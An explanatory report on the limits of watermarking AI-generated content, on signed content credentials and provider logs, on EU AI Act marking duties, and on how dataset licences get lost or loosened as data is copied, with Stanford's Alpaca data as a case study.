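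*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves that no watermark built on a code of this kind can work reliably once an attacker can change more than half the bits, and it gives constructions that work up to that limit. Replacing every bit with a coin toss changes about half of them and leaves nothing of the codeword, so a detector that still recognised the result would also flag random strings. For an alphabet of q symbols, the limit is a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols. If each word carries one bit, an attacker who replaces words at random has to replace nearly every word to reach the limit, because a random replacement matches the old bit half the time.

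Real editing isn't random, though, and a single inserted word shifts everything after it. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, built the first pseudorandom code that survives a fixed share of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if an attacker chooses them. Each symbol records its position, so a detector can realign a damaged text. But the code needs far more entropy per word than the roughly one bit that Christ, Golowich and colleagues estimate for ordinary writing.

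Their own code works with a fixed amount of entropy per token, however small. It also survives edits by an attacker who knows the detection key, so a provider could let anyone check for the mark without making it easier to remove. However, the proof that outsiders can't notice the mark depends on a new and little-tested conjecture. The share of edits the mark is guaranteed to survive also shrinks with roughly the seventh power of the entropy, so halving the entropy reduces that share to about 1/128 of its previous value. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it gives no percentage for a real essay.

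Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, built codes that let anyone embed a mark but require a secret key to detect it. For binary codes, they prove that the mark survives only for edits whose share of the text shrinks as the text gets longer. For example, if the permitted number of edits grows with the square root of the length, 10,000 bits can take 100 edits (1%) and a million bits can take 1,000 (0.1%).

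### Cost, quality and the ordinary user

The impossibility theorem doesn't establish how much damage or effort removal must involve. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, come closest to doing so. They put an image watermark in the generator's starting noise and hide it with a fresh secret transformation for each picture. They measure an attack by how far it moves that starting noise, and prove that no efficient attacker does meaningfully better than someone who adds plain random noise √2 (about 1.41) times as large. Knowledge and skill therefore reduce the change an attacker needs by at most about 30% compared with random noise.

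The proof assumes that the attacker sends all queries to the detector before seeing the picture whose watermark is to be removed. Lee and Chang consider this realistic because public services limit the number of queries per account. But the theorem doesn't cover attackers who check a single picture repeatedly, which a public detector also allows.

An edit that barely changes how an image looks can also change much of its hidden code. Francati and colleagues found that an ordinary crop and resize flipped about half the hidden bits of a leading image watermark based on pseudorandom codes, while the picture still looked intact. Someone who crops a picture only to improve its composition can therefore exceed the limit unintentionally. For text, *CORE-BREW* (2026), a watermark that carries a message of several bits, is designed only to survive moderate edits with few false positives.

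Who makes the changes also matters. Yossef and colleagues argue that someone who sees only the output can't tell which details the prompt asked for and which the model chose, so removing the model's choices risks spoiling the content. This may hinder a stranger who reposts a picture, but it won't hinder a student who wrote the prompt and knows what the assignment requires.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem is about people who keep changing the content until the watermark is gone. Zhang's team accepts that a weak watermark can still be useful, partly because it makes cheating and spreading misinformation less convenient.

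## Do signed metadata and records kept by the provider hold up better?

A watermark has to survive inside content that other people can change. The main alternatives put the evidence in a signed statement attached to the file or in a record the provider keeps. Signed statements are easily lost, and a provider's record depends on the provider's cooperation.

### How a content credential is made and checked

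Most signed metadata follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Adobe, the BBC and a number of camera makers have adopted it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. The coalition's technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, calls the software or hardware that makes a credential a claim generator. For a new picture, it works roughly like this:

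1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as which tool made it and what edits followed. In a sample on the website imgkey, the assertions record a colour adjustment and then a crop.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short string of bits that acts as a seal. A typical hash has 256 bits, and changing one pixel flips about half of them. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The calculation skips the part of the file that will hold the credential.
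3. It combines the hashes of the picture and the assertions into one document, the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and adds a certificate, in which a trusted authority confirms who owns the matching public key.

The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest. C2PA specifies the order in which a verifier checks it. The verifier first finds the latest manifest and its claim, then checks the signature, the time-stamp and whether the authority has revoked the certificate. Next it checks the assertions and any earlier manifests. Finally, it recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the claim.

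The time-stamp matters because certificates expire. A trusted time-stamp lets a verifier confirm many years later that the certificate was valid on the day of signing.

Honest editing doesn't have to break the chain of signed records. A program that supports the standard keeps the old manifest and adds a new, signed one that describes the edit. If a program that doesn't support the standard changes the picture but leaves the old credential in place, the hashes no longer match and the verifier reports an alteration. This check needs no threshold, and its false-positive rate is negligible because two different files have about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of sharing a hash.

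### What the signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed these statements and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the statements are true. C2PA bases trust on the identity of the signer, which is usually the company behind the camera or software. *Identity Assertion* (2024), an add-on to the standard, therefore lets a named person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and state their own part in making the work. Without something like it, a credential that names a photographer shows only that a program recorded the name.

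Anthropic says its credential signals that Claude processed the file. People use Claude to convert files as well as create them, so a chart someone drew by hand may carry the same credential as one Claude created.

*Authenticated Contradictions*, mentioned earlier, discusses how signatures and watermarks can contradict each other. If a program signs a statement that a person made a picture, but the pixels carry an image generator's watermark, each check succeeds when run alone, so a verifier that checks only the signature will present a generated picture as human work.

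### How credentials disappear

Forging a credential takes a stolen key or a dishonest signer, but losing one takes no skill. A verifier can't tell a file that has lost its credential from one that never had one. Anthropic lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ordinary ways to lose the metadata. A screenshot loses it because the phone or computer makes a new file that copies only the picture's appearance.

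Online platforms are the larger problem, because most people see pictures there. A platform usually compresses each upload again, which changes the pixels, so the hash in the old credential would no longer match even if the platform copied the credential across. To keep the chain intact, the platform has to sign a new manifest that records the compression, which takes deliberate engineering.

In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's generator Sora, which carried a content credential, to eight social apps (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps. Only one told users it wasn't real*). Only YouTube told users. One video isn't enough to estimate how often credentials survive uploading, and the other platforms may have kept the credential without showing it, though that makes little difference to viewers.

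Credentials therefore suit people who want to prove where something came from. A newspaper that signs its photographs has good reason to keep the credential in place and to ask its partners to do so. Someone who passes off a generated picture as a photograph has reason to remove the credential, and can do so by taking a screenshot.

### Looking up a credential that has gone missing

A provider can guard against this by keeping a copy of each manifest in a database, but it then needs a way to find the right entry from a picture that has lost its manifest. It can use a watermark that carries an identifier, or a perceptual fingerprint. Unlike the hash in a credential, a perceptual fingerprint is designed to give similar pictures similar codes.

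A simple fingerprinting method might shrink the picture to a small grid of grey squares and record, for each of 64 positions, whether a square is brighter than its neighbour. Compression or a colour filter flips only a few of the 64 bits. The database returns entries whose fingerprints differ from the picture's by no more than, say, 10 bits.

A system that combines all three would first look for a signed credential. If it found none, it would read the watermark and use the identifier in it to fetch the manifest. If the watermark was unreadable, it would search by fingerprint. The layers fail under different changes, as the table shows for a typical picture.

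| What happens to the picture | Signed credential | Watermark | Fingerprint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the file | Valid | Readable | Finds the entry |
| Small edit, credential left in place | Reports an alteration | Usually readable | Usually finds the entry |
| Screenshot or metadata stripped | Gone | Usually readable | Usually finds the entry |
| Heavy crop, rotation or mirroring | Gone or reports an alteration | Depends on the scheme | Often fails |
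| Another model redraws it | Gone | Often gone, depending on the scheme | May find the entry if the layout is unchanged |
| Its generator never marked or registered it | Nothing to find | Nothing to find | Nothing to find |

The row on redrawing shows the main reason to use a fingerprint. A coarse fingerprint records the broad layout, which regeneration mostly leaves alone. This suggests that fingerprints are useful where many watermarks are weakest, though it is an inference from how fingerprints work and not a measured survival rate.

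The weakness of fingerprints is false matches. If the 64 bits in the codes of unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, two codes would differ by 10 bits or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons, so a search through 10 billion entries at that threshold would return about 100 unrelated pictures. Longer codes make chance matches far rarer, but they can't tell apart photographs that two tourists took of the same tower from the same spot, because the pictures look alike.

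A watermark with an identifier avoids this search because it points to one entry. But the detector has to recover the whole identifier, which is harder than detecting that a mark is present. The fingerprint can also help catch a watermark copied onto a different picture, because the identifier will lead to an entry that looks nothing like that picture. This check takes only one comparison, so a 1 in 100 million chance of a false match is low enough.

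A recovered credential is weaker than one that never left the file. The picture has changed, so its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, and it can be linked to the entry only by resemblance. Swapping one face in a crowd might flip none of the 64 bits used for matching. Someone has to compare the copy with the original to see whether the difference matters, so the provider must have stored the original or at least a small version of it.

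The combination also fails when nobody knows which database to search. The European Commission's Code of Practice requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They must do at least one of the following: adopt a common method for sending queries to the right detector, run a shared detector, put a publicly readable signpost in the content that names the detector to use, or find another solution that achieves the same result. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the second draft had made a publicly readable watermark compulsory for images, audio and video, and the final version made it optional. One argument for the change is that anyone who can read a signpost can also locate it, so it is probably the easiest mark in the file to remove. The Code accordingly says that the chosen solution must not weaken the other watermarks.

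### Keeping a copy of every answer

Text copied out of a chat window has no file to hold a credential, and paraphrasing weakens its watermark. A provider can instead store everything its model writes and search those records for text similar in meaning to the passage being checked. This method doesn't rely on a mark in the text, so a paraphrase has nothing to remove. To escape the search, someone would have to change the passage's meaning, or at least alter it enough that the software no longer detects the similarity.

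In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested whether searching a database of stored outputs can detect paraphrased AI text. They filled the database with 15 million texts from a version of T5-XXL, a Google language model. The search finds the stored output most similar to a suspect text and flags the suspect text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. It caught 80% to 97% of paraphrased outputs, depending on the setting, and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts.

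Those figures are better than most results for word-level watermarks after paraphrase, although the tests used different models and paraphrasers. The method also works on predictable text, where a watermark has few choices to influence. But Sadasivan and colleagues reported that repeated paraphrasing weakened this kind of detector too.

A store of 15 million texts is also small for a popular chatbot. A service that writes 100 million answers a day would reach 1.5 billion in 15 days, a hundred times as many. If each stored text had an independent chance of a false match and the threshold stayed the same, the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to about 63%. That is a worst case, because many stored answers resemble one another, and a human text that doesn't match one of them probably won't match its near-copies either. Still, a growing store needs a stricter threshold, which misses more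 paraphrases. An investigator can offset some of this by searching only a limited period, such as the weeks before an essay was due.

A large company can afford to store its model's answers, although searching them quickly costs more than storing them. An answer of 300 words takes up about 2 kilobytes, and a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning takes up about 3 more. Storing 100 million answers a day would therefore take roughly half a terabyte daily, or 180 terabytes a year.

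Privacy is the more serious objection. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and the answers often repeat those details. Thieves would target a permanent, searchable archive of these answers, and courts would order providers to disclose material from it. Even a search that returns only yes or no would leak information. For example, an employer could paste in a resignation letter and learn that somebody had asked a chatbot to write a very similar one.

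The Code addresses this objection by restricting logs, which limits their use against laundering. Signatories may log outputs, but they must record only output data, protect it, limit how long they keep it and delete it securely once it has served its purpose. The Code creates no general duty to retain prompts. Users must also be able to control what the provider logs and for how long, so a student who intends to launder an essay can presumably switch logging off first. Freshfields points out that the first draft required fingerprinting and logging "where necessary". The final Code makes both optional.

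A log also depends on the company that keeps it. A teacher who wants to check one essay would have to ask every provider the student might have used, and each would have to agree to search. Logs can't cover models that people download and run on their own computers, because no provider sees the text. Watermarks have the same gap, but developers can at least try to build a watermark into the model's weights, which they can't do with a log.

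Some human texts will also match for innocent reasons. If thousands of people ask why the Roman Republic fell, the store will contain thousands of similar short accounts, and a student who has read a standard textbook may write another, so a match shows only that the essay is ordinary. A long match in unusual content is much stronger evidence. Unlike a watermark score, it also comes with a stored text that the provider can show to whoever judges the case and that an accused student can dispute.

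### What EU law asks of a mark that people can remove

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect them as artificial. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. It has applied to older systems since 2 December, because a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus gave their providers more time. The law firm Paul Weiss puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

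The Act requires a provider's methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only as far as current technology allows. The standard also depends on the type of content and the cost of marking it. A provider whose mark disappears under some attack hasn't necessarily broken the law, but it may have if a better mark was available at a reasonable price.

According to Paul Weiss, the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 exempt some output from marking, including source code, very short outputs such as single words and captions, and messages between machines. Grammar checks, format conversion and minor cropping are also exempt. The Commission approved these guidelines on 20 July 2026, but they apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, as the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains.

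The voluntary Code of Practice explains what the four adjectives mean. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed in July that following the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that uses its own methods must show that they are adequate, and the Commission says different national authorities will assess this case by case. By 18 November the European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

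The Code applies its quality standards to all of a provider's marks combined, so a credential that any screenshot removes is acceptable if the watermark beside it survives. A single layer is enough only for loose text and for closed physical products that keep their output inside the device. A provider may also switch to a single method later if it can prove that the method performs at least as well as the required combination.

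Signatories must ensure that their marks withstand typical processing, including printing a picture and scanning it again. They must also assess how well the marks resist deliberate attacks, choosing threats that are plausible for their product. The Code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their marks against internal benchmarks, and the authorities can review the results.

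These requirements are hard to meet for text. Paraphrasing and translation also count as typical processing, yet a thorough machine rewrite hid most SynthID-Text marks from the detector in the tests described earlier. Text outside a file has no second layer of marking to make up for the loss. A provider can answer that nothing better is technically feasible at an acceptable cost. That answer is reasonable for now, because semantic watermarks survive such rewrites better but need far more computation. It will become harder to defend if someone greatly reduces the computation they need.

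Signatories must also provide a detector, generally free of charge. Paul Weiss says this goes beyond the express marking duty, while the European Commission says the Code adds nothing to the Act. The Commission has the stronger argument, because the Act requires outputs to be "detectable" and a secret mark without a detector hardly meets that description.

If the content can reach the general public, the public must have access to the detector. For text watermarks, a provider may limit the detector to verified experts, as Anthropic does, as long as these watermarks remain less reliable. Each result must state, where feasible, whether it rests on metadata, a watermark or something else. Users can download a signed copy of the result that includes a hash of the content they checked, which makes the result harder to misquote. The provider must delete the submitted content immediately after the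 check.

A provider that replaces its detector must also make sure the new one can read content marked earlier. A provider that closes down without a successor must hand its detector to the authorities. Otherwise, every picture it had marked would lose its evidence of origin when its servers shut down, even if no one had changed the files.

### Is removal itself against the rules?

Article 50(2) applies to companies that provide AI systems and places no duty on a person who takes a screenshot or paraphrases an answer. The restrictions that do exist come mostly from the Code and bind its signatories.

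Signatories must make their best efforts to keep existing metadata when their systems alter a marked file. They may replace it for legitimate reasons, such as keeping it accurate after an edit. Their terms of use or documentation must also forbid users to deliberately remove or tamper with metadata, a requirement that the media standards body IPTC highlights. For open-source systems, the documentation need only recommend leaving the metadata intact.

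This prohibition covers only metadata. The Code doesn't require a signatory to forbid customers from paraphrasing away a text watermark or redrawing a picture, perhaps because nobody could tell such a ban from a ban on editing. A user who does something the terms forbid has broken a contract with the provider, which can close the account if it finds out.

The Code is stricter about tools. Signatories may not sell, offer or promote tools "whose purpose is to circumvent" machine-readable marks, including both watermarks and metadata. Because the ban depends on a tool's purpose, signatories may still offer an ordinary paraphrasing feature, even though it weakens watermarks. The ban does not apply to the developers who released removal tools within days of Anthropic's announcement unless they have signed the Code.

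Platforms probably strip more credentials than anyone else, but they face the lightest rule. The Code only encourages signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve the metadata. Google, Meta and Microsoft have all signed, and together they own YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn, so this voluntary measure could preserve more credentials than all the binding ones.

Publishing AI-generated content can create a separate duty to disclose, whether or not the watermark survives. Under Article 50(4), organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to Paul Weiss, the provider's hidden mark doesn't satisfy this duty. A company that strips the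 watermark from a deepfake and publishes it without a label therefore breaks the law by omitting the label, even if removing the watermark was legal.

The AI Act's duty to disclose wouldn't normally apply to a hobbyist's fake photograph or a student's essay, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. The duty is also hard to enforce against the people it does cover. An authority that suspects an unlabelled video is a deepfake has to show that it is artificial, which is harder once someone has removed the mark.

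## What happens to a dataset's licence as it is copied and repackaged?

A dataset's licence is often just a text file or a few words on a web page. Unlike a content credential, it is usually not tied to the data, so people can easily lose or change it when copying.

### Where the terms are written down

The licence text grants permission and sets the conditions. Even permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who passes the material on to include the licence text and the copyright notice, which names the rights holder. Share-alike licences also require adaptations to keep the same terms. Non-commercial licences rule out business use, and some licences written for AI models ban particular uses.

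Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models and datasets, shows a dataset's licence as a short tag, such as "mit", at the top of its page. The tag comes from the header of the dataset card, a description that the uploader writes. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) describes filling in the equivalent card for a model as mostly manual, which leaves room for mistakes and gaps. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub, where developers share code, detects licences automatically but recognises only 49.

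A dataset's licence text, copyright notice, tag and card can therefore conflict. People who reuse the data mostly rely on the tag, which is the easiest of the four to get wrong.

### How the terms get lost

Developers often merge hundreds of datasets into one collection. If two of them have different share-alike licences, each licence requires the whole collection to be released under that licence's terms, so no single licence satisfies both. Mahari and colleagues found that people who repackage such data frequently replace the share-alike terms with stricter or looser ones. Developers who cite only the collection also fail to credit the people who made its parts.

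Reposting is simpler. The new page needs a new card, and the uploader picks a tag again, perhaps without having seen the original licence.

Adding annotations to a dataset creates a second set of rights. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, researchers took paragraphs from more than 500 Wikipedia articles and paid workers to write more than 100,000 questions about them. The researchers can license the questions, but they didn't write the paragraphs, and a single licence tag for the whole dataset can't show that difference.

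A model can also rewrite the data, and a word-for-word comparison with the original then finds few matches. Training on the data removes even more of the evidence, because the resulting weights file contains no licence text and comes with a new model card. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) call the gradual loss of obligations along this chain "licence drift". They found that only about 21% of models trained on non-commercial datasets had a non-commercial licence, and only about 4% of those trained on share-alike datasets had a share-alike licence.

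### Missing and loosened tags

Mahari and colleagues audited 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, which developers use to teach a trained model to follow instructions. The collections contained 1,858 datasets. Annotators looked for any licence the creators had given the data, ignoring licences for the accompanying code. They then compared what they found with the listings on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to code and data.

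The three sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The annotators couldn't find a licence for 31%, so many of the datasets with no listed licence did have one.

The audit also reports error rates above 50%, which are easy to misread because they count missing licence tags as errors. On Hugging Face, the listing disagreed with the annotators for 65% of the datasets, but about three quarters of these had no tag. The audit calls 27% of Hugging Face's listings too permissive, which also includes restricted datasets with no tag.

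The clearest evidence of loosened terms comes from the 432 datasets that the annotators classed as non-commercial or academic-only. Hugging Face showed a restriction for 93 of them, no licence for 217 and a licence allowing commercial use for 122 (28%). For a company choosing data, the 462 datasets that Hugging Face listed as open to commercial use matter more. The annotators agreed with that listing for only 176 of them (38%). They found no data licence for another 164 and classed the remaining 122 as restricted.

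These percentages depend heavily on a few large collections. Five of the 44 collections supply 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets, and the auditors didn't remove overlaps, so one practice in a large collection can count hundreds of times. The auditors also treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, although these terms are a contract and may not bind people who never agreed to them.

Missing licences are still common. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face*, a 2026 scan of about 2.9 million models, found no licence on almost 70% of them. The scan can't show whether the licences listed on the rest are correct. RedMonk gives the example of a model trained using Meta's Llama and released under the Apache licence, which the model's developer has no right to apply.

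### Restrictions dropped by applications

Jewitt and colleagues studied licence drift using 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models collected from Hugging Face up to April 2025. They searched GitHub for Python code that loads any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes", and confirmed that 6,999 were in use, in 136,375 repositories. They then compared each model's licence with the licences of the applications that use it.

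Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) were classed as violations. In almost all of these, the model had restrictions but the application had a permissive licence. Each link was counted separately, so a model with a thousand applications counts a thousand times. For links between a dataset and a model, the rate was 17.5%.

In 85% of the violations at the application stage, a permissively licensed application contains a model with an AI-specific licence. If these cases didn't count, the violation rate would be about 5%. The researchers count them because such licences commonly require an application to include the model's terms, even when the application's own code has a different licence.

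Code that loads a model by name often downloads it only when the program runs, so the repository may contain no copy of it. An MIT licence on that repository may cover only the developer's code. The 35.5% is therefore better read as the share of links where the application's licence doesn't reflect the model's restrictions than as the share of developers who broke a licence.

The rate depends just as much on the choice of rules. It fell from 35.5% to 3.2% when the researchers checked compatibility with a table used by the European Commission's licensing tool, and to 1.1% with a table from an earlier academic study. Both tables come from conventional software licensing and largely miss the use restrictions in AI licences, so the rates they give are probably too low. But because the rate varies thirtyfold depending on the rules used, it can't establish how many applications are unlawful.

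### Permissive tags with nothing behind them

Even when a licence tag is correct, the documents that the licence requires may be missing. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues use the term "permissive-washing" for labelling something as free to use while leaving out the licence text or copyright notice.

The study traced 124,278 chains that run from a dataset through a model to an application, excluding models with no "likes" and applications with no stars. The main test used only chains in which all three parts had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause licence. That left 1,015 datasets, 4,077 models and 16,408 applications. Software then searched each one's files for at least 90% of the licence text and for a valid copyright notice.

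The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models, but from 8% of the applications. Both the text and a notice came with 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models, compared with 74% of applications. Large organisations did no better. Seven of the 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed verified organisations on Hugging Face had both.

The auditors argue that the licence text grants the permission, so reuse without it may fall outside the licence and leave ordinary copyright in force. That seems too strict where only the text is missing, since an uploader who selects the MIT tag has made their intention fairly clear and anyone can look up the MIT licence. A missing copyright notice is harder to replace. Google's popular language model bert-base-uncased comes with its licence text but doesn't name a copyright holder, so a developer who wants to comply has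 no notice to copy.

The auditors next took the few datasets and models that had both documents and searched for the same copyright notice further down the chain, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. They found the dataset's notice in the model in 27.59% of cases, and the model's notice in the application in 5.75%. A developer who gave credit in different words would count as having dropped the notice.

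### Why the rates can't be multiplied

The headline percentages from the three audits have very different denominators.

| Rate | What it measures | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | Restricted datasets that Hugging Face listed as open to commercial use | 122 of 432 |
| 35.5% | Links from a model to an application that broke the study's compatibility rules | 128,568 of 362,424 |
| 96.5% | Permissively tagged datasets without the full licence text | 979 of 1,015 |
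| 95.8% | Permissively tagged models without the full licence text | 3,906 of 4,077 |
| 27.59% | Links from a fully documented dataset to a model that kept the dataset's notice | 16 of 58 |
| 5.75% | Links from a fully documented model to an application that kept the model's notice | 121 of 2,104 |

The 27.59% figure is based on only 58 links. Even if the links were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 18% and 40%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the links come from so few datasets.

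The audit also measured how often notices survive along whole chains. Among 27 applications built on a fully documented dataset and a fully documented model, 12 (44%) kept both notices. A developer who keeps one notice is probably more likely to keep the other, and if one organisation made both the dataset and the model, a single line may count as both notices. Multiplying the last two rates gives a much lower figure, 1.6%, but those rates concern different notices, and most of the models in the last row weren't trained on the datasets in the row above.

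Combining different audits would be even worse, because most of the 35.5% involves models with restrictive licences, while the 96.5% and 95.8% cover only permissively tagged material. All the rates for whole chains also leave out most models on Hugging Face, because only 7.1% declare their training data.

### The Alpaca data

In March 2023 a team at Stanford released Alpaca, a small model that follows instructions (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023). To make its training data, they took 175 examples written by people and had OpenAI's model text-davinci-003 produce about 52,000 more, for less than $500. They then trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on the results.

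Their announcement prohibited all commercial use for three reasons: LLaMA had a non-commercial licence, OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models, and they hadn't designed adequate safety measures. They also put the green-list watermark described earlier on the text from Alpaca's public demo, so that others could recognise it. The training data had no comparable mark, so users had to learn its terms from the accompanying documents.

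The licensing paperwork was inconsistent from the start of the chain. The README in the Stanford Alpaca GitHub repository puts the dataset under CC BY-NC 4.0, which allows only non-commercial use, and the repository's data licence file contains the text of that licence. But the datasheet, *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset* by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, gives the licence as ODC-By, which requires attribution but allows commercial use. The datasheet also rules out commercial use that competes with OpenAI, yet its answer to whether any third party has imposed restrictions is "no".

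Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card* gives a third answer, putting both code and data under Apache 2.0. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* records the repository's GitHub tag as Apache 2.0 too, though that is the licence for the code. Someone who checked only one of these places could get the terms wrong in good faith.

The licences on the copies vary in the same way. *Licenses and whatnot*, from the low-cost Alpaca reproduction alpaca-lora, added an ODC-By licence file for the data. Ecosyste.ms lists AlpacaDataCleaned, a corrected version of the dataset, under Apache 2.0. Labelbox's *Stanford Alpaca 7B Training Dataset* (2023) gives the same licence for its copy of the original. Baselight lists a 51,760-row repost, apparently of a version of the data, under CC0, a public-domain dedication that allows commercial use without permission.

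The terms didn't always loosen. InnerI, in *945-alpaca*, published 945 rows under CC BY-NC 4.0 and linked to Stanford's dataset as the source.

Of the looser labels, only CC0 doesn't appear in Stanford's own documents. The datasheet lists ODC-By and the model card lists Apache 2.0, so people who used these labels may have copied them from there. ODC-By governs rights in the database as a whole, not in its individual contents, so it wouldn't override a restriction on the answers themselves.

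### Is this laundering?

This is laundering in the sense used here, because the data stayed useful but lost its licence terms. The audits didn't test whether anyone meant this to happen. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong tag may misrepresent what the uploader intended. They measure the tag anyway because later users rely on it.

In Mahari and colleagues' audit, Hugging Face listed 122 restricted datasets as open to commercial use but only three commercially usable datasets as restricted. Random errors would be less lopsided, but the auditors found a likely innocent explanation. Contributors often mistake the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data, and because code licences are mostly permissive, this mistake nearly always makes the terms look looser.

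The other two sites support that explanation. Of the 432 restricted datasets, GitHub listed 58 as commercially usable and gave no licence for the rest, as one would expect of a system built to recognise software licences. Papers with Code more often erred in the other direction, listing 23 commercially usable datasets as restricted and seven restricted ones as commercially usable. Any deliberate loosening of terms would therefore have been limited to some sites.

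Stalnaker and colleagues note that developers often give licence compliance low priority, partly because they seldom face consequences. The resulting licence tag can look the same whether someone carelessly failed to check the original terms or, worse, knowingly replaced them. An edit that replaced a non-commercial licence soon after a customer asked about commercial use would suggest to an investigator that the change was deliberate.

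The writer Andy Baio made a broader charge in *AI Data Laundering* (2022), describing an "academic-to-commercial pipeline" in which researchers collect material and release it under an open licence, and companies then build products with it. In a passage quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2022), he argued that leaving this work to non-commercial groups lets companies "avoid accountability and potential legal liability". One of his examples in *AI Data Laundering* was a Meta video generator trained partly on WebVid-10M, a dataset of 10.7 million clips scraped from Shutterstock. The clips still had Shutterstock's visible watermarks on them, so their origin was clear even though any need to ask for permission had disappeared.

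One can reply that researchers have their own reasons for making datasets. Taori and colleagues built Alpaca because academics lacked easy access to a model of similar ability that they could study, and they openly ruled out commercial use. Universities and other academic institutions helped create 69% of the datasets in Mahari and colleagues' audit, so academic origin is normal and doesn't suggest a scheme. A company also can't simply rely on a university's legal defence, because US courts look at the particular use. The companies in recent lawsuits over AI training have had to defend their own copying.

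This reply answers the claim that research datasets are a front for business well, but it is weaker against Baio's point about accountability. A photographer who finds her work in a product may have to trace it through a company, a university and a scraper, each of which can refer her to its own source. The charge is most convincing where a company paid for or directed the research and then used the result. Showing this requires contracts and funding records, because licence tags don't record it.

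### Does the licence bind someone who trains on the data?

A copyright licence matters only where the law would otherwise forbid the use. The Creative Commons licence on the Alpaca data includes a term to this effect, under which its conditions don't apply where a copyright exception already allows the use. If an exception covers training, a company could train on data licensed only for non-commercial use without breaking the licence.

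US courts have disagreed about whether training AI on copyrighted work falls under fair use, an exception to copyright. In 2025 one federal judge found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, and another ruled largely for Meta in a similar case. A third rejected the defence for Ross Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's summaries of court cases to build a competing legal search tool. An appeals court also ruled against Ross in September 2026 but distinguished its tool from generative AI, as The Rio Times (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

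Mahari and colleagues argue that fair use is less likely to protect training on a dataset like SQuAD than training on novels. Fair use depends partly on whether the new use has a different purpose from the original. Novelists write for readers, so training a model on their novels is a new purpose. But when people write questions and answers specifically to train models, training on them is the original purpose.

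The argument depends on the dataset's creators holding a copyright in it, which is doubtful for Alpaca. A model generated nearly all the answers, and it is unsettled whether anyone owns the copyright in such text. If nobody does, CC BY-NC can restrict little more than the selection and arrangement of the examples. OpenAI's terms might still apply as a contract, but mainly to those who accepted them. In the EU, dataset creators can have a separate database right, but a copyright exception permits data mining under certain conditions.

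Even where the licence binds, it may not cover models trained on the data. Most of these licences were written for software or creative works, and it is unclear whether a trained model counts as a "derivative work". If a developer trains a model on share-alike data and releases it under the MIT licence, the original terms are lost, but the developer may not have breached them.

Redistribution is different, because someone who reposts a dataset or ships a model copies the dataset or model itself. US courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licences, and in 2024 a French appeals court awarded substantial damages for breaching one. The legal case for enforcing a licence is therefore stronger against someone who reposts a dataset with a looser licence tag than against a company that later trains on it. But the reposter usually has less money, and there is less to gain from suing them.

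### What the proposed remedies would catch

The easiest remedy is for Hugging Face to check for licence information at upload. Its policy already calls for a licence file, but the site doesn't enforce this. It could refuse an upload tagged as MIT until the uploader adds the licence text and names a copyright holder. That would fill most of the gaps found in the permissive-washing audit and give later users a notice to copy.

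Checking for a licence file wouldn't show whether the uploader had the right to grant the licence. Books3, a collection of pirated books that circulated under the MIT licence, would pass if the correct MIT text were attached. If the site generated the file automatically from the licence tag, a wrong tag would produce an official-looking file with the wrong licence.

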